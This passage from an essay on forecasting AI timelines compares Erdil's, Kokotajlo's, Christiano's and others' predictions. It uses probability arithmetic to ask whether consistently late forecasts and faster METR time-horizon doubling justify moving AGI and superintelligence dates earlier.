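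Erdil's two numbers are consistent only if progress is fairly slow without the loop. If there is a 20% chance of full automation soon after a rapid loop, the other 80% of cases must contribute the remaining 30 percentage points for the median to fall in 2040. In those cases, the chance of full automation by 2040 is only 30/80, or about 38%. Evidence about the loop would therefore change Erdil's date far more than another record in mathematics. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

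Other forecasters are closer to Kokotajlo. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster pace, but also worries that some have gone too far and now expect superintelligence in 2027.

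### Whether past underestimates justify earlier dates

If nearly every forecast has been too slow, the case for moving them all earlier by some standard amount depends on how many of the errors were independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 30% likely that forecasts have a lasting bias, and that a biased forecast is too slow 80% of the time and an unbiased one 50%. Five independent misses, all too slow, would raise that probability to 82%. But the misses on mathematics, programming and revenue all followed from reasoning models and the training that came with them. If the misses amount to only two independent observations, the probability rises to 52%.

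The timing of the scoring also exaggerates the bias. Todd wrote in October about several forecasts for the end of December. A forecast that was too low can fail as soon as events pass it, but one that was too high can't fail until its deadline. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Similarly, a mathematics forecast for 2054 has already failed, but a forecast of superintelligence for 2027 can't fail before 2028.

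Some older forecasts were too early and others too late. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010, and he later changed the date to 2040. Most of Todd's panel correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had a large effect on employment or economic output. Forecasters have underestimated AI's test performance far more consistently than its effects on the world. Milestones such as TED-AI depend on abilities that the tests cover poorly.

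The direction of a forecaster's past revisions also doesn't predict the next one. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, from 2027 to the end of 2030. A reader who extrapolated that trend in January would have moved their own date later, which was the wrong direction, just before the coding results arrived. Lifland's median moved earlier over four years, from 2060 to 2031, then later to 2035, and then earlier again.

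Cotra's second forecast, of 100 hours, may have been an overcorrection. By November 2026, recent models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, or 40 hours. This was well above the 24 hours in the first forecast, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months, reaching 100 hours would take almost five more months. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

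Correcting the assumption that failed seems better than subtracting years from the final date. A forecaster who still expects time horizons to double every seven months should switch to about four. A milestone seven doublings away would then arrive in 28 months instead of 49. For a forecaster who already uses four months, moving the date again would count the same evidence twice. Both should probably give more weight to surprisingly early dates than they did in 2025, because even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, had a revenue figure that was too low.
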